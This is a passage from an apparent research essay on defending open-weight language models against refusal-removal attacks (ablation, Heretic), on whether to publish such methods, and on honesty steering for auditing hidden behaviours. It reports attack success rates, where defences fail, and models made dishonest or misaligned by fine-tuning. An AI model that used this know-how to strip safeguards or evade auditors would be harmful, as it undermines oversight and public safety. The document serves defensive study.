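| INSEP, Qwen2.5 7B | Harm score, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.17 | 78.2% → 78.3% |

The decoy takes about two minutes of computing per attempt, and it kept the attack success rate under standard ablation below 10% in all six model families in the main tests. It reduces usefulness slightly more than the table shows, because Llama also complied with fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious (91.6%, down from 94.8%). A further edit raised compliance with these requests to 99.2% but also raised Heretic's success rate slightly, to 22.3%.

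INSEP was tested on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, against five attacks and alongside six older defences. Brugere and colleagues ranked the defences with a score that penalises models for becoming useless:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − needless refusals) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

For Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP, average harm across the five attacks was 0.075, the lowest quality measure was 0.936, and MMLU accuracy did not fall, so the score was about (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87. The undefended model scored 0.47, and the best older defence scored 0.61.

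This kind of score matters because a broken model can look safe. One older defence, LAT, reduced harm to 0.003 in a small Llama model, but that model also refused 86% of harmless requests. Each of the six older defences scored worse than no defence on at least two of the eight models.

### Why hardened models may not stay hardened

Defences against removing refusal have often failed when attackers switched to a different method. On Llama 3 8B, two older defences, LAT and ReFAT, held the success rate of standard ablation attacks to 6.8% and 4.4%. Heretic, a different attack, succeeded 82.3% and 85.3% of the time against them, nearly as often as with no defence.

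Muhamed and colleagues also tested attackers who repeat the attack up to eight times, each time on the model they have already altered. Attack success reached 65% against a version of their own defence with more decoys, and between 58% and 75% against three of the strongest older defences. The repeated attacks also made the models worse. After the last round, the model with decoys scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama. That might deter someone who wants a capable assistant for crime, though the model could still be good enough to write scam emails.

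Neither study tested attackers who fine-tune the hardened model, which is the obvious next step. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't get the original weights, so their defence is of little use for a model whose unprotected version is already public. Brugere and colleagues didn't test attackers who optimise a new direction on the hardened model, and they describe INSEP as making attacks harder rather than impossible.

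Hardening could also interfere with detection. INSEP shrinks a separation very similar to the one Messenger's scanner measures. A hardened model might therefore look tampered with, so auditors would need to know which defence the developer had used.

Both defences protect only refusal. Someone could in principle train a model to hide its signal for missing knowledge in the same way, but nobody tried this in these studies. Hiding this signal might also be counterproductive, because developers use such signals to detect when a model is bluffing.

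### Whether to publish the methods

Researchers could withhold findings that would make tampering easier. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discuss a related worry, that understanding models better will advance their capabilities faster than their safety. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely but first showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, partly because publication can't be undone.

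The researchers they consulted disagreed. One of them, Richard, thought it was clearly good to publish almost all such work. Stephen Casper argued that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Neel Nanda made a similar point and opposed secrecy because he thought the field needed to get much better at interpretability. In 2024, Nanda co-authored Arditi and colleagues' paper on the refusal direction.

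Readers' replies to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* were also divided. One argued that so few people worked on interpretability that open publication would help safety more than it helped anyone else. Another doubted that safety insights could be kept separate from capability gains, since an insight good enough to align a model would probably also help improve it. A third objected to secrecy because tools become good when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them.

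That last argument fits the history of abliteration uncomfortably well, because public use also improved the tools for removing refusal. But publication made the defences possible too. Decoy Direction Optimization and INSEP both start from the published method, and Hurtado's audit checks for the trace that method leaves. Secrecy would probably not have delayed the attack for long, because the method is simple.

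Researchers can also publish a finding without releasing a ready-to-use attack. Fogel and colleagues described their backdoor but kept the poisoned weights private, and Brugere and colleagues released none of the models they had attacked. The same compromise seems sensible for research on controlling a model's honesty. Defenders benefit from knowing that a vector can make a model bluff, but most of them don't need a tested vector for a popular model.

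Companies that sell access to steering could block features whose labels sound dangerous, but Korznikov and colleagues found that features with harmless labels can also weaken refusal. Checking the model's output and limiting the steering strength would probably be more effective than blocking by label. The strictest option is to give users no control over steering, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

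### Repairing honesty with the same tools

Restrictions would also hinder people who want to make models more honest. In 2026, researchers tested this use of steering on Llama 3.3 70B. They took 50 situations in which a model might lie, had Llama respond under honest and malicious instructions, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier gave them a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

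They then steered only the tokens on the dishonest side, in one of two ways. With r as a unit vector for honesty, m as the boundary and t as a target on the honest side, the simplest versions are

h becomes h + (t − r·h) r  (move to the target)

h becomes h + 2(m − r·h) r  (reflect across the boundary)

Suppose that m is 4 and t is 7. The first method moves an activation with 2 units of honesty to 7, while the second, reflection, moves it to 6. For an activation with 3.9 units, just below the boundary, the first method adds 3.1 units and reflection adds only 0.2. Reflection therefore does less damage when the classifier wrongly places an ordinary token just below the boundary.

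On the MASK test for lying, the model's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with reflection. Another model also compared steered and unsteered answers on ordinary tasks, where choosing the steered answer 50% of the time would mean no loss of quality. It chose the steered answer about 42% of the time with reflection, but only about 9% of the time with the target method. Few companies would accept such a large loss of quality to get the highest honesty score.

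The same direction worked on models that had become dishonest in other ways. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a copy of Llama broadly misaligned, with a MASK score of 46.2%. Steering with the original model's direction raised the score to as much as 79.4%. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so steering restored the model's honesty more fully than its other behaviour.

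The most useful result for detecting sabotage came from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that steering towards honesty made it harder for their AI investigator to discover hidden behaviours. With the new direction, an investigator succeeded in 83 to 91% of attempts on two groups of the benchmark's models, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the original honesty-steering tool. The researchers attribute the improvement to their choice of examples and of where in the model to steer. If the result holds elsewhere, steering may be one of the best tools for the auditors companies are about to hire, provided the companies let them change activations.

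Someone could presumably reverse the direction to make a model less honest, and the researchers invited readers to challenge them on such dual uses. But a ban on publishing or studying these directions would deprive defenders of a promising audit tool, and a capable insider could still compute a direction privately.

Limiting who can steer production models would have much smaller drawbacks. Auditors can work on a separate copy, as long as signing and attestation show that it matches the model users get. The main loss would be steering that corrects a model's honesty while people use it, which isn't ready for general use. The researchers estimate only about a 40% chance that it can run all the time without adjustment for each deployment. If it improves, companies will have a good reason to build steering into their serving software, and will then have to protect the steering vector as carefully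 as the weights.
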